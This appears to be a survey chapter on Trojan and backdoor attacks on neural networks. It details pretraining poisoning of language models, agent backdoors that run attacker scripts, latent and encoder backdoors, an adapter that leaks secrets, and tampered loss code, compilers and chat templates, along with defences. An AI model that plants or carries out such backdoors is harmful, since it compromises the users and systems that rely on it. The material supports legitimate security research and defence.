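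Smaller experiments gave the same pattern for other payloads. One made a model switch from English to German. Another used fine-tuning to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. For this second experiment, Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to the attack success rate, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset:

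success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

With 20 poisoned examples, the equation gives 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. With 40, it gives 85% and 84%. A hundredfold increase in data therefore makes some difference near the threshold but almost none above it. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data, so this one may not hold outside the range they tested.

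The required number also varies with training settings. In a fine-tuning test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at the highest learning rate and 90 examples at the lowest. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training batch also made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned examples.

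### Poison that survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Trojan planted in pretraining data could survive the further training a model normally gets before use and make an AI agent take a harmful action. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. An outsider may be able to poison that much, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that edits to Wikipedia alone could poison about 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset.

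Each model then went through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on good answers, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. This produced an agent that writes commands for a computer to run. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker could change the script at any time.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary string, a company's name in a file path, which a user's own request might contain. They gave each model about 1,000 prompts per trigger and let it answer each one 32 times. The table shows the results after all the clean training, averaged over three seeds:

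| Model size | Ordinary string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The chance of success on a single try was lower. At 4 billion parameters it was 50.9% for the ordinary string and 1.8% for the rare one. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would produce the payload at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts.

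The gap between the triggers is partly due to the different tasks. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is a plausible step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which Hu and colleagues had removed requests to download or install anything. Without a trigger, at most 0.06% of answers to the unrelated tasks contained the payload, and no answers to a standard set of command-line prompts did. The trigger-free tests did not include the same set-up requests with a different company's path, so it is unclear how specific the ordinary trigger is.

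Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger. The conversations had a success rate of only 3.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary string. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the model a belief it can apply in new settings, whereas later training easily overwrites an imitated response. They did not test this directly.

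### What the two studies say about scale

The headline results of the two studies measure different things:

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Clean data | Grows with model size | 100 billion tokens at every size |
| Poison | 100, 250 or 500 documents | 0.1% of tokens, roughly 500,000 documents |
| Payload | Gibberish | A specific working command |
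| Time of the main measurement | During and at the end of pretraining | After all later training |
| Success | A large average rise in perplexity | The command appears at least once in 32 tries |

Souly and colleagues show that the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple payload hardly changes as models and datasets grow together. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, every model saw the same amount of poison and clean data, and the larger ones were more vulnerable. Both results suggest that size does not protect a model, but the second is less certain because the models differed in more than size. The smallest trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25. Results also varied widely between seeds, ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the ordinary string.

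The figure of 250 documents does not hold for the harder attack. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, running each once and giving larger models more clean data. The final success rate was 0.0% every time. Their documents were much shorter, at roughly 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much poisoned text as in the earlier study. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload on 1.4% of prompts. These experiments don't show how many documents it would take to plant a reliable Trojan of this kind in a much larger commercial model.

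### Inspecting the training data

The simplest checks look for unusual examples before training. Chen and colleagues considered counting the images for each label, but these counts are already uneven in real datasets, so a few dozen extra images do not stand out. They also removed the 5% of images furthest from the average image, but this caught none of the poisoned images in the two kinds of attack they tested.

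Severi and colleagues tried three more advanced filters on their malware data. The first removes files that fall into tight clusters. The second removes the 15% of files that score highest on a statistical test called spectral signatures. The third, an isolation forest, removes files that are easy to separate from the rest. The table shows the results for the neural network with two kinds of trigger, one that uses rare feature values and one that imitates combinations of values common in harmless programs. Each attack used 6,000 poisoned files among about 300,000 clean harmless ones.

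| Filter | Rare values: poisoned files removed | Rare values: clean files removed | Common values: poisoned files removed | Common values: clean files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 3,075 | 137,597 | 1,610 | 120,401 |
| Spectral signatures | 906 | 45,000 | 904 | 45,000 |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 14,512 | 175 | 13,289 |

The isolation forest removed every poisoned file with rare values, but only 3% of those with common ones. It succeeded only when the search was limited to the 32 most important features. On the full set, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. Spectral signatures did no better than removing 15% of the files at random, which would catch about 900 poisoned ones. Clustering discarded so much clean data that the attack with rare values became slightly stronger. Using common values to blend in weakens the attack, however. Before any filtering, the trigger with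 common values let only 15% of the malware through, compared with 59% for the one with rare values.

Activation clustering checks the training data after the model has been trained. The defender runs every training example through the model, records the activations in the last hidden layer and divides each class into two groups. If a class splits cleanly, one group may be the poisoned examples, which the model assigns to that class because of the trigger. The method relies on poisoned examples producing different activations from normal ones. Tang and colleagues found that with a source-specific Trojan, the activations of poisoned and normal images overlap, and the attacker's target class no longer splits more cleanly than the others.

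They proposed a test that compares all the classes with one another. It treats an image's activations as the sum of a part that identifies the class and a part that reflects variation such as lighting or pose:

r = μ + ε

If the variation ε follows the same pattern in every class, the defender can learn that pattern from a small set of clean images. A class is then suspicious if two values of μ fit it much better than one. This assumption is reasonable for faces and road signs but may fail where some classes vary far more than others.

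Both methods compare examples that share a label, and pretraining text has no labels. Developers can filter documents instead, but Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document. If an attacker published 2,500 documents and a filter removed 90% of them, 250 would remain, the same number that was enough for the gibberish payload. A filter for strange strings or imitation conversations would also miss ordinary prose about ordinary file paths. Hu and colleagues did not test any filters, and they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

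### Training further on clean data

More training on clean data may remove the poison's effect even if the developer cannot find the poisoned examples. It almost removed the effect in the digit-reading networks of Liu and colleagues, and Souly and colleagues saw similar results in some of their smaller tests. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. Their language-switching Trojan weakened only slowly during further clean pretraining, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

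More targeted training weakened that Trojan faster. Souly and colleagues trained the models to answer German questions in English, and 100 such examples cut the Trojan's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But this training directly opposed the payload of switching to German, and a real defender would not know which payload to oppose. Hu and colleagues say the pretraining Trojans of the earlier study survived later training, but Souly and colleagues state that they did not test whether the Trojans survive realistic post-training.

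The sticker calculation suggests why ordinary clean training can fail. Examples without the trigger contribute nothing to the trigger's weight, so they can weaken the Trojan only indirectly, through weights that it shares with other features. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, clean training even made the Trojan easier to activate. The pretrained 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload on 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary string. This rose to 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, because the model had learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands, and was 92.7% after the last stage. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the Trojan, even with the right trigger.

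## Model-based Trojans, passed on when a model is reused

Unlike an attacker who supplies poisoned data, a model-based attacker trains the model, usually with white-box access, and can check that the Trojan works before passing the model on.

The victim may be a company that downloads a free model and either fine-tunes it or builds it into a larger system. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that 2,220 of 16,167 machine-learning projects active on GitHub in 2016 used at least one of five popular pretrained image models. A Trojaned model can also arrive later, as an update to a component already in use.

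Adapting a trained model to a new task is called transfer learning. An image model has two parts here. The feature extractor E turns an image x into a list of numbers, called features, and the classifier C turns the features into a label, so the output is C(E(x)). The user usually keeps the extractor, either freezing its weights or fine-tuning some or all of them, and trains a new classifier for their own labels. Jin and colleagues subdivide model-based Trojans by whether the attacker changes the classifier, the extractor or both, which largely determines whether the Trojan survives reuse.

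### Building a Trojan without the training data

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, considered an attacker who has a finished model but none of the data that its developer trained it on. Their attack has four steps:

1. **Select internal neurons.** The attacker decides on the trigger's shape and position, but not yet its colours. They then pick a neuron in a middle layer with strong connections to the layer before it, measured by adding up the absolute values of its incoming weights.
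2. **Optimise the trigger.** A program adjusts the pixels inside the shape to bring the neuron's activation a close to a high target value t, by reducing the cost (t − a)². This resembles training, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. In one face-recognition test, the activation rose from 0 to 107.
3. **Reconstruct substitute training data.** For each label, the program starts with a neutral image, such as an average of many faces, and adjusts it until the model assigns that label with high confidence. The result rarely looks like the real person, but it can stand in for their photographs during retraining.
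4. **Retrain part of the network.** Each reconstructed image appears once with its own label and once with the trigger and the attacker's label. Only the layers after the selected neuron change.

Retraining strengthens the path from the selected neuron to the attacker's label. It also weakens other paths to that label, so that ordinary images do not receive it by mistake.

The table shows the results for four networks. "Original data" comes from the dataset that accompanied each model, and "other data" from a different public source.

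| Task | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success, original data | Attack success, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Positive or negative sentences | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |

A fifth network steered a simulated car. Its steering error rose from 0.018 to 0.393 when a billboard with the trigger was in view, and the car left the road.

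An attacker can hide a three-point loss that might alert a careful user. Liu, Ma and colleagues also retrained VGG16, a well-known image classifier, on the same public benchmark they used to test it. The Trojaned copy scored 71.0%, 2.7 points above the original, and the trigger worked on at least 99% of images. The gain came from overfitting to the benchmark, but a user comparing scores would pick the Trojaned copy.

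The attack needs little equipment. Liu, Ma and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. They write that the attack takes less than a day even for a very complex model, but their timings for the face-recognition network add up to about 3.6 days, almost all of it spent reconstructing images.

### Why the trigger is not an arbitrary patch

In BadNets, Gu and colleagues could use a flower or a yellow square as the trigger because they had real training data and could train the network to detect it. This is harder for an attacker who retrains only some layers on reconstructed images. An arbitrary logo tends to affect many neurons slightly, so retraining would have to enlarge many weights at once, which disrupts the model's normal behaviour. An optimised trigger strongly activates an existing neuron, and retraining only has to connect that neuron to the attacker's label.

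Liu, Ma and colleagues tried the alternative on the face-recognition network by finding neurons that responded to an arbitrary logo and strengthening their links to the output. The logo then worked on 64% of images, and clean accuracy fell to 65%. A trigger optimised for the output neuron itself worked on only 18.7% of the original data, compared with 100% for one optimised for an internal neuron. Clean accuracy was the same for both. An attacker who optimises the trigger for an internal neuron therefore gives up control over its colours but needs less data and less retraining.

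### How replacing the classifier breaks the Trojan

The Trojan depends on a path from the selected neuron to a particular label. When the user replaces the classifier, the label and the last part of the path disappear. The user's own data contains no triggers, so training the new classifier does not rebuild the path. Jin and colleagues regard this as a fatal disadvantage of attacks that rely on the classifier.

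A Trojan can still do some damage after a model is adapted to a new task. Liu, Ma and colleagues took their Trojaned age-recognition model, replaced its last two layers and trained it to recognise gender. On normal photographs, its accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 76.7% for a model adapted from the clean original. On photographs with the trigger, the figures were 56.0% and 74.8%. The attacker could no longer choose the answer, but the trigger still disrupted the remaining layers enough to bring accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

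### Moving the Trojan into the feature extractor

The attacker can keep control after the classifier changes by making the extractor produce almost the same features for a triggered input as for a genuine example of the target class. Any reasonable new classifier will then give both inputs the same label, because it receives nearly the same features for each.

The attack by Ji, Zhang and colleagues targets one chosen input at a time, such as a photograph of the attacker's face. The attacker needs one reference input from the target class but doesn't need to know the user's classifier, data or fine-tuning method. A program makes noisy copies of both inputs and finds the features that stay large and steady across the copies. It then estimates how changing each weight would affect those features, and adjusts only the weights that move the chosen input's features strongly towards the reference's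 while barely changing the reference's own.

They tested the attack on systems for skin-cancer screening, speech recognition and face verification. The chosen inputs received the attacker's label in 96% to 98% of trials, and accuracy on other inputs changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. However, the trigger covers only one input and its noisy versions, much like the single photograph that Chen and colleagues planted through poisoned data, and the attacker cannot add it to somebody else's face.

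*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the latent backdoor, which an attacker plants in a "teacher" model that lacks the target label. Its trigger works on any image. For example, the attacker might release a teacher for German road signs with a Trojan aimed at the US stop sign, and wait for someone to adapt it into a "student" model for American roads.

The attacker first retrains the teacher on a task that includes the target class, and then optimises a trigger whose features resemble those of that class. Next, they train the model to reduce this loss:

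loss = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ·D(E(x*), φ)

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss for the model F on a clean image x with label y, x* is the image with the trigger, and E gives the features at a chosen layer. The average of the target class's features is φ, D is the mean squared difference, and λ balances the two terms.

Suppose there are three features and stop signs average (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). Before training, a speed-limit sign with the trigger gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.3), so D = (0.49 + 0.36 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.37. After training, it might give (0.88, 0.12, 0.79), which reduces D to 0.0003.

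Finally, the attacker restores the teacher's original classifier, which removes the target label, and publishes the model with the usual advice about which layers to freeze.

| Task | Attack success, 3 to 50 target images | Attack success, one target image | Student's clean accuracy, Trojaned teacher | Student's clean accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
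| Road signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The accuracy figures are for the attacks with several target images. Yao and colleagues describe them as comparable, but the face-recognition student lost 5.6 points of accuracy. A user would notice the drop only by also building a student from a clean teacher.

The attack also worked when the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the student's training data. Phone photographs of real stop signs gave a success rate of 100%. In a test on politicians' faces, one teacher could carry Trojans for nine people, but the success rate fell to 60%. An attacker could therefore target several people in the hope that a future system will include one of them.

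Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method, cannot check the teacher for this Trojan because it needs the target label. When Yao and colleagues ran it on an infected student, it produced a pattern very different from the real trigger.

### Pretrained encoders

Many developers now start from an encoder, a general-purpose feature extractor pretrained on a very large dataset. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) traces attacks on image encoders from poisoned pretraining data to BadEncoder, which modifies the encoder's weights, and then to attacks on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Attacks that retrain an encoder are model-based, while those that edit its weights without training are neuron-level.

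Latent backdoors assume that users will freeze part of the network. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, designed a Trojan for users who fine-tune the whole encoder. The attacker doesn't see the user's data but has to anticipate the kind of task and the target class, and collect some similar images. The attack has three stages:

- The attacker simulates several users' fine-tuning and looks for a trigger that will work afterwards.
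- They train the encoder on the expected task and the Trojan together.
- They train it to suppress the Trojan before release.

In the main test, the user adapted an encoder to sort satellite images into 45 classes. Before fine-tuning, the trigger worked on 0.01% of images. After fine-tuning on entirely clean data, it worked on 87%, and clean accuracy was 93%. Under the same conditions, the trigger worked on about 2% of images with the latent-backdoor method and 22% with the best of the other three earlier methods. The released encoder classified only 2% of clean satellite images correctly, about the same as guessing, so the trigger's initial success rate may have been low partly because the encoder could not yet do the task.

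*Poison-then-Hide* usually reports a success rate that includes images already belonging to the target class, which can overstate how often the trigger works. In a test on tissue slides with only two classes, the latent-backdoor method scored 57% by this measure, but the trigger switched only 1.9% of the images from the other class to the target.

By this stricter measure, the new attack still worked when the attacker and the user had different satellite datasets that shared the target class, "parking lot". The rate was 87% for ResNet-50, an older type of image network, 49% for CLIP and 40% for DINOv2, another widely used encoder. The attack failed when the datasets differed more. In a test with photographed house numbers, the rate was 45% when the user's data came from the same dataset as the attacker's, but 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits.

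Clean fine-tuning appears to activate the Trojan because it restores the features that the task needs, some of which the trigger also uses. Consistent with this, encoders that learned the task better while the attacker was planting the Trojan tended to have higher attack success rates after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). In some other models, the Trojan stays dormant until another ordinary step, compilation, activates it.

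### Shared language models

Developers also share language models and adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change how a model behaves. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes an adapter that adds a Trojan to an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. Training took about three hours on one Apple computer. If the context indicates that the model can run commands on a computer, the model covertly sends out a password or similar secret at the start of the conversation and then answers normally. The Trojan does nothing in plain chat, so someone who tests the model only in chat would miss it.

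The Trojan activated in all 20 trials with system instructions meant to prevent it. A safe file format would not help, because the file contains no malicious program. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend controls around the model, such as decoy secrets, logs of the names the system looks up on the internet, and a list of the names it may look up. These controls let a defender detect or block the leak without finding the Trojan in the weights.

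### Fine-tuning as a defence

Users often fine-tune a downloaded model, and this sometimes removes a Trojan. In *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019) Trojaned an extractor for everyday photographs and trained a second network to turn a picture of any target into a small trigger. This lets the attacker choose the target after the model is in service. A user then adapted the extractor to recognise flowers.

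| Attack | What the user trained on clean data | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor, faces (Yao and colleagues) | Last two of 16 layers | 100% |
| Latent backdoor, faces (Yao and colleagues) | Any layer before the 14th, which held the Trojan | 0% |
| Programmable Trojan, flowers (Ji, Liu and colleagues) | New classifier only | 38.2% |
| Programmable Trojan, flowers (Ji, Liu and colleagues) | New classifier and the extractor's convolutional layers | 18.2% |
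| Chosen inputs, three systems (Ji, Zhang and colleagues) | Whole system | 96–98% |
| *Poison-then-Hide*, satellite images | Whole encoder | 87.1% |

The latent backdoor needs the trigger's features to match those of the target class, and changing an earlier layer disturbs the match. The attack on chosen inputs is harder to remove, probably because it alters the model's response in a very small region that clean examples rarely reach. However, Ji, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning easily erased changes close to the output and that a middle layer usually worked best for the attacker.

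A cautious user would therefore fine-tune more layers than the model's supplier recommends. Yao and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they fine-tuned more layers on a fixed amount of data. But in the flower test, training the convolutional layers as well raised clean accuracy from 91.6% to 95.2% and roughly halved the attack success rate. The effect on accuracy depends on how much data the user has and how much the new task differs from the old one.

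Fine-tuning can also undo repairs to a Trojaned model. One common repair, fine-pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. In *Poison-then-Hide*, fine-pruning the satellite model after the Trojan had become active cut the attack success rate to 20%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 62%. Further clean training restored accuracy to 92% but raised the attack success rate to 48%. Another repair, which trains a new encoder to imitate a cleaner one, reduced the attack success rate to below 4%, but in the worst case it rose to 47% after fine-tuning. Testing only straight after the repair would have overstated the effectiveness of both methods.

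CLIP-Inspector, a specialised defence that uses trigger inversion to examine CLIP models, did better. It flagged all five Trojaned models and reduced the attack success rate to 2%, with clean accuracy at 95%. It does not cover other encoders.

Haryati and Zychlinski cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which Trojans in language models survived further fine-tuning, training on human preferences and training against adversarial prompts. A user who adapts a downloaded model should test the final version with the tools and permissions it will have in use, and repeat the test after each further round of training.

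## Library-based Trojans, planted through software

Even a developer who has checked the training data and the weights relies on other people's software to train, compile and run the model. Software can play a part in an attack in three ways:

- A framework, or a package it depends on, contains an accidental flaw that an attacker exploits.
- Someone puts malicious code into software that trains, compiles or runs the model.
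- The software is genuine, but an attacker has prepared a model that changes its behaviour when the software processes it.

By the six questions used earlier to name a family, only malicious code makes a Trojan library-based. An accidental flaw does not count because nobody planted it, and a prepared model is a model-based Trojan because the attacker changed only the model. A flaw needs to be patched, malicious code needs to be removed from the software, and a prepared model needs to be replaced, because reinstalling the same compiler would not help.

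### Accidental flaws in frameworks

A machine-learning framework supplies ready-made parts for building and running networks. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined the frameworks TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch. Each relied on many other packages to read images, process sound or do arithmetic. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and 97 dependencies. Caffe had about 127,000 lines but 137 dependencies.

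The study found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received numbers in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Eleven of the 15 were in OpenCV, an image-processing library. Xiao and colleagues list twelve as causing crashes or denial of service (making a program unavailable). One was in numpy, an arithmetic package, where a function looped forever when given an empty list. A specially made sound file could therefore hang a TensorFlow program that classified city noises.

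Jin and colleagues place these flaws in the library-based family. The malformed file resembles a trigger, since the program works normally until it receives the file. But a crash is a poor fit for a Trojan, because it is noticeable immediately and doesn't let the attacker choose the model's answer.

Memory errors come closer to being Trojans. Some of the flaws let data from an image file spill into memory outside its allotted space. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker could use this to overwrite a classifier's answer or skip part of the model. From the outside, this would look like a Trojan, because a special image would produce a chosen label. They used a malformed image to take remote control of a computer running one of Caffe's sample programs, but did not demonstrate a changed label. An attacker with that much control could then plant a real Trojan. A programmer who added such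 a flaw on purpose would already have planted one, and it might be impossible to tell from the code that the flaw was deliberate.

Developers have since fixed many of the 2017 flaws, but there are others. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 3,049 vulnerabilities in deep-learning software. These are openings that attackers might find, not confirmed Trojans.

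### Altered loss code

The attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov plants a Trojan through the code that computes the loss. Suppose the city's contractor trains the road-sign classifier on clean photographs but uses an altered library. For each batch of photographs, the library computes the ordinary loss. It then makes copies of the photographs, adds a yellow sticker to each, labels them "80 km/h" and computes a second loss on these copies. It returns a weighted sum of the two:

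loss = a·L(main) + b·L(Trojan)

Here a and b are at least 0 and add up to 1. The rest of the training program is unmodified and reduces this loss as it would any other.

The model does not learn the Trojan if b is too small, and it makes mistakes on ordinary photographs if b is too large. The best balance depends on the data and the model, and it can also shift during training. An attacker who trains the model can try several values of b, but one who alters library code cannot, because they see neither the data nor the model and can't adjust the code once it is in use.

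The code therefore calculates a and b during training, using the multiple gradient descent algorithm. It finds the gradient of each loss separately and chooses the a and b that make the combined gradient, a·g(main) + b·g(Trojan), as short as possible. Unless this combined gradient is zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers both losses.

Take a model with only two weights, where g(main) is (2, 0), g(Trojan) is (−2, 4) and the step size is 0.01. The two tasks disagree about the first weight, because raising it increases the main loss and reduces the Trojan loss. The table compares three choices:

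| a and b | Combined slope | Length of slope | Change in main loss | Change in Trojan loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | (−1, 3) | 3.2 | +0.02 | −0.14 |

The method picks the first row, where the model improves at both tasks. Equal weights would teach the Trojan faster but stop progress on the main task, and the third choice would make the model worse at the main task. The slopes will differ for the next batch, so the code may choose other values.

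Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on several tasks. In the table, "Trojan accuracy" is how often the model gives the attacker's intended answer when the trigger is present.

| Main task | Trigger and payload | Clean accuracy, before and after | Trojan accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern, answer "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
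| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | One pixel, answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene, answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 0%, 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns, add or multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1% (multiplying), 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel, identify four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judge film reviews | A name, answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

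The result in the last row looks stronger than it is, because the clean model already classified 53% of the reviews containing the name as positive. Identifying people was the hardest payload, and 62% would be too unreliable for many purposes.

Choosing the weights automatically during training improved accuracy modestly. In the number-reading test, clean accuracy was 96.0% with the automatic method and 94.5% when the main task and the two Trojans had equal weight. Equal weighting also made the Trojans 1.4 and 2.0 points less accurate. The automatic method's main benefit for the attacker is that it needs no trial and error. The attacker must still know roughly what inputs the model will receive, because a trigger such as a white pixel would be useless in photographs of the Arctic.

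The extra calculations slow training down and use more memory. The basic attack adds one forward pass and two backward passes for every batch it alters. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced this overhead by altering only a tenth of the batches. Even without that reduction, a developer might notice the overhead only if they knew how much time and memory the same job normally needs on the same machine, and many frameworks have no such baseline.

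### A malicious compiler

Altered loss code leaves its Trojan in the weights, where a scan might find it. ImpNet avoids the weights by acting after training. Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used deep-learning compiler, so that it adds a trigger detector to the model's computational graph. The compiled model then in effect calculates:

output = (1 − t) × normal output + t × attacker's output

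The detector sets t to 1 if it finds the trigger and to 0 otherwise.

A network that learns a trigger from examples recognises it only approximately, whereas ImpNet's detector follows an exact rule. In the tests, the detector worked on 100% of triggered inputs and did not change accuracy on clean inputs. Retraining the model would not help a user with a tampered compiler, because the next compilation would add the detector again.

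The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it is the spacing between several occurrences of the same word, and the attacker can choose a different word each time. In an image, it is a pattern of slightly altered colour values in a 10-by-10-pixel patch, too faint for a person to see.

These triggers are hard to find by trial and error. In the text example, Clifford and colleagues allow nine spacings and seven repetitions, which gives 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, combinations. A determined defender who knew the style of trigger and had a fast model could search them all. The image trigger has 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 values that can each match the pattern or not, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to search.

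### Genuine software that activates a prepared model

An attacker can also leave the software unmodified and exploit the small numerical changes it makes. Quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer bits, is the simpler case. Suppose three connections carry the sticker's signal to the "80 km/h" neuron, with weights of 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. These add up to 0, so the sticker has no effect. Rounding them to whole numbers gives 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1, so the sticker now pushes the model towards "80 km/h". Real quantisation uses finer steps, but an attacker can still train a model to exploit them.

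Clifford and colleagues compared published attacks and report an average success rate of 99.7% for a 2021 quantisation attack by Ma and colleagues. Accuracy on clean inputs was slightly higher than without the Trojan. Later researchers extended the idea to large language models.

Compilation changes numbers less obviously. Computers store most fractions approximately and round after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each sum rounds down to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

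Compilers change the order of operations to save time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give this example of two steps that a compiler merges into one:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 becomes 0.1x + 0.2

The two formulas are mathematically equal, but the computer rounds at different points in each. Compilation changed the outputs of three ordinary image classifiers by less than a millionth, and every label stayed the same on 100 test images.

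The attack turns these tiny differences into a different label. It has four steps:

1. The attacker splits the network at its first activation layer, which changes negative values to 0.
2. They optimise a trigger so that it tends to produce larger values there than clean images do.
3. They compile the first part of the network, compare its values with those of the original, and look for a threshold that a triggered image exceeds only after compilation.
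4. They build this threshold into the network and fine-tune the remaining layers to give the attacker's label when a value exceeds it, and the correct label otherwise.

For example, a triggered image might produce 5.000001 in the original model and 5.000003 in the compiled one. Subtracting a threshold of 5.000002 makes the original model's value slightly negative, so the activation layer sets it to 0. The compiled model's value stays slightly positive, and the later layers are trained to respond to it.

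Chen, Peng and colleagues tested six image models with three unmodified compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), each on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance. After compilation, it worked on every image in 20 of the 36 combinations of model, compiler and hardware, and on 96.6% to 99.99% of images in the rest, though they report 100% as the headline figure. On clean images, the original and compiled models gave the same label at least 99.9% of the time.

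A buyer who tests the model before compiling it would probably miss the Trojan. Four detection methods, including Neural Cleanse, gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean ones. Testing after compilation is harder because trigger inversion requires gradients, and compiled models often lack the functions to calculate them. The prepared models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean versions, but a buyer rarely has a clean version for comparison.

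The attack works best when the attacker knows which compiler the victim will use. In some prepared models, the Trojan also worked with other compilers, with varying success. An attacker can instead restrict the Trojan to one configuration. One model had an attack success rate of 99.8% with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card and about 11%, the rate for guessing, in the other five configurations. Fine-tuning three models before compilation reduced the attack success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models.

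#### Natural triggers in popular models

Chen, Peng and colleagues also searched unmodified models for inputs whose labels change after compilation. They downloaded and compiled 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face. For each model, a program adjusted images until the two highest-scoring labels were almost tied. If compilation changed which label scored highest, the program replaced unimportant pixels with random values for as long as the label still changed at least 80% of the time. The remaining pixels formed a "natural trigger". The search succeeded for 31 of the 100 models.

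The result shows that agreement on ordinary test images cannot guarantee that a compiled model behaves like the original on every input. It does not show that anyone had attacked those 31 models. Any classifier has inputs on which two labels are almost tied, and a tiny numerical difference can reverse their order. After the models were published, the researchers created the triggers themselves by searching for such ties. The triggers were fairly large, and the search did not aim for a label chosen in advance.

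### Code that runs alongside the model

Some malicious software changes a network's input but leaves its weights and calculations intact. Attackers can put such software in a chat template, for example. This is a small program that arranges a conversation into the text format a language model requires, and it runs every time someone uses the model. In GGUF, a popular file format for quantised models, the template comes in the same file as the weights.

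Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed the template so that it inserts a hidden instruction before the conversation when the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. Otherwise the template produces the same output as the original, so the Trojan cannot affect clean accuracy. The attacker does not have to train the model or access the victim's computer, and only needs to be able to publish a modified copy of the file.

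The first test used factual questions and an instruction to answer them incorrectly but plausibly. Across eighteen models from seven families, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present. The wrong answers were fluent and often close to the truth. In another test, the instruction was to include the attacker's link, and the models did so about 90% of the time when the link was visible.

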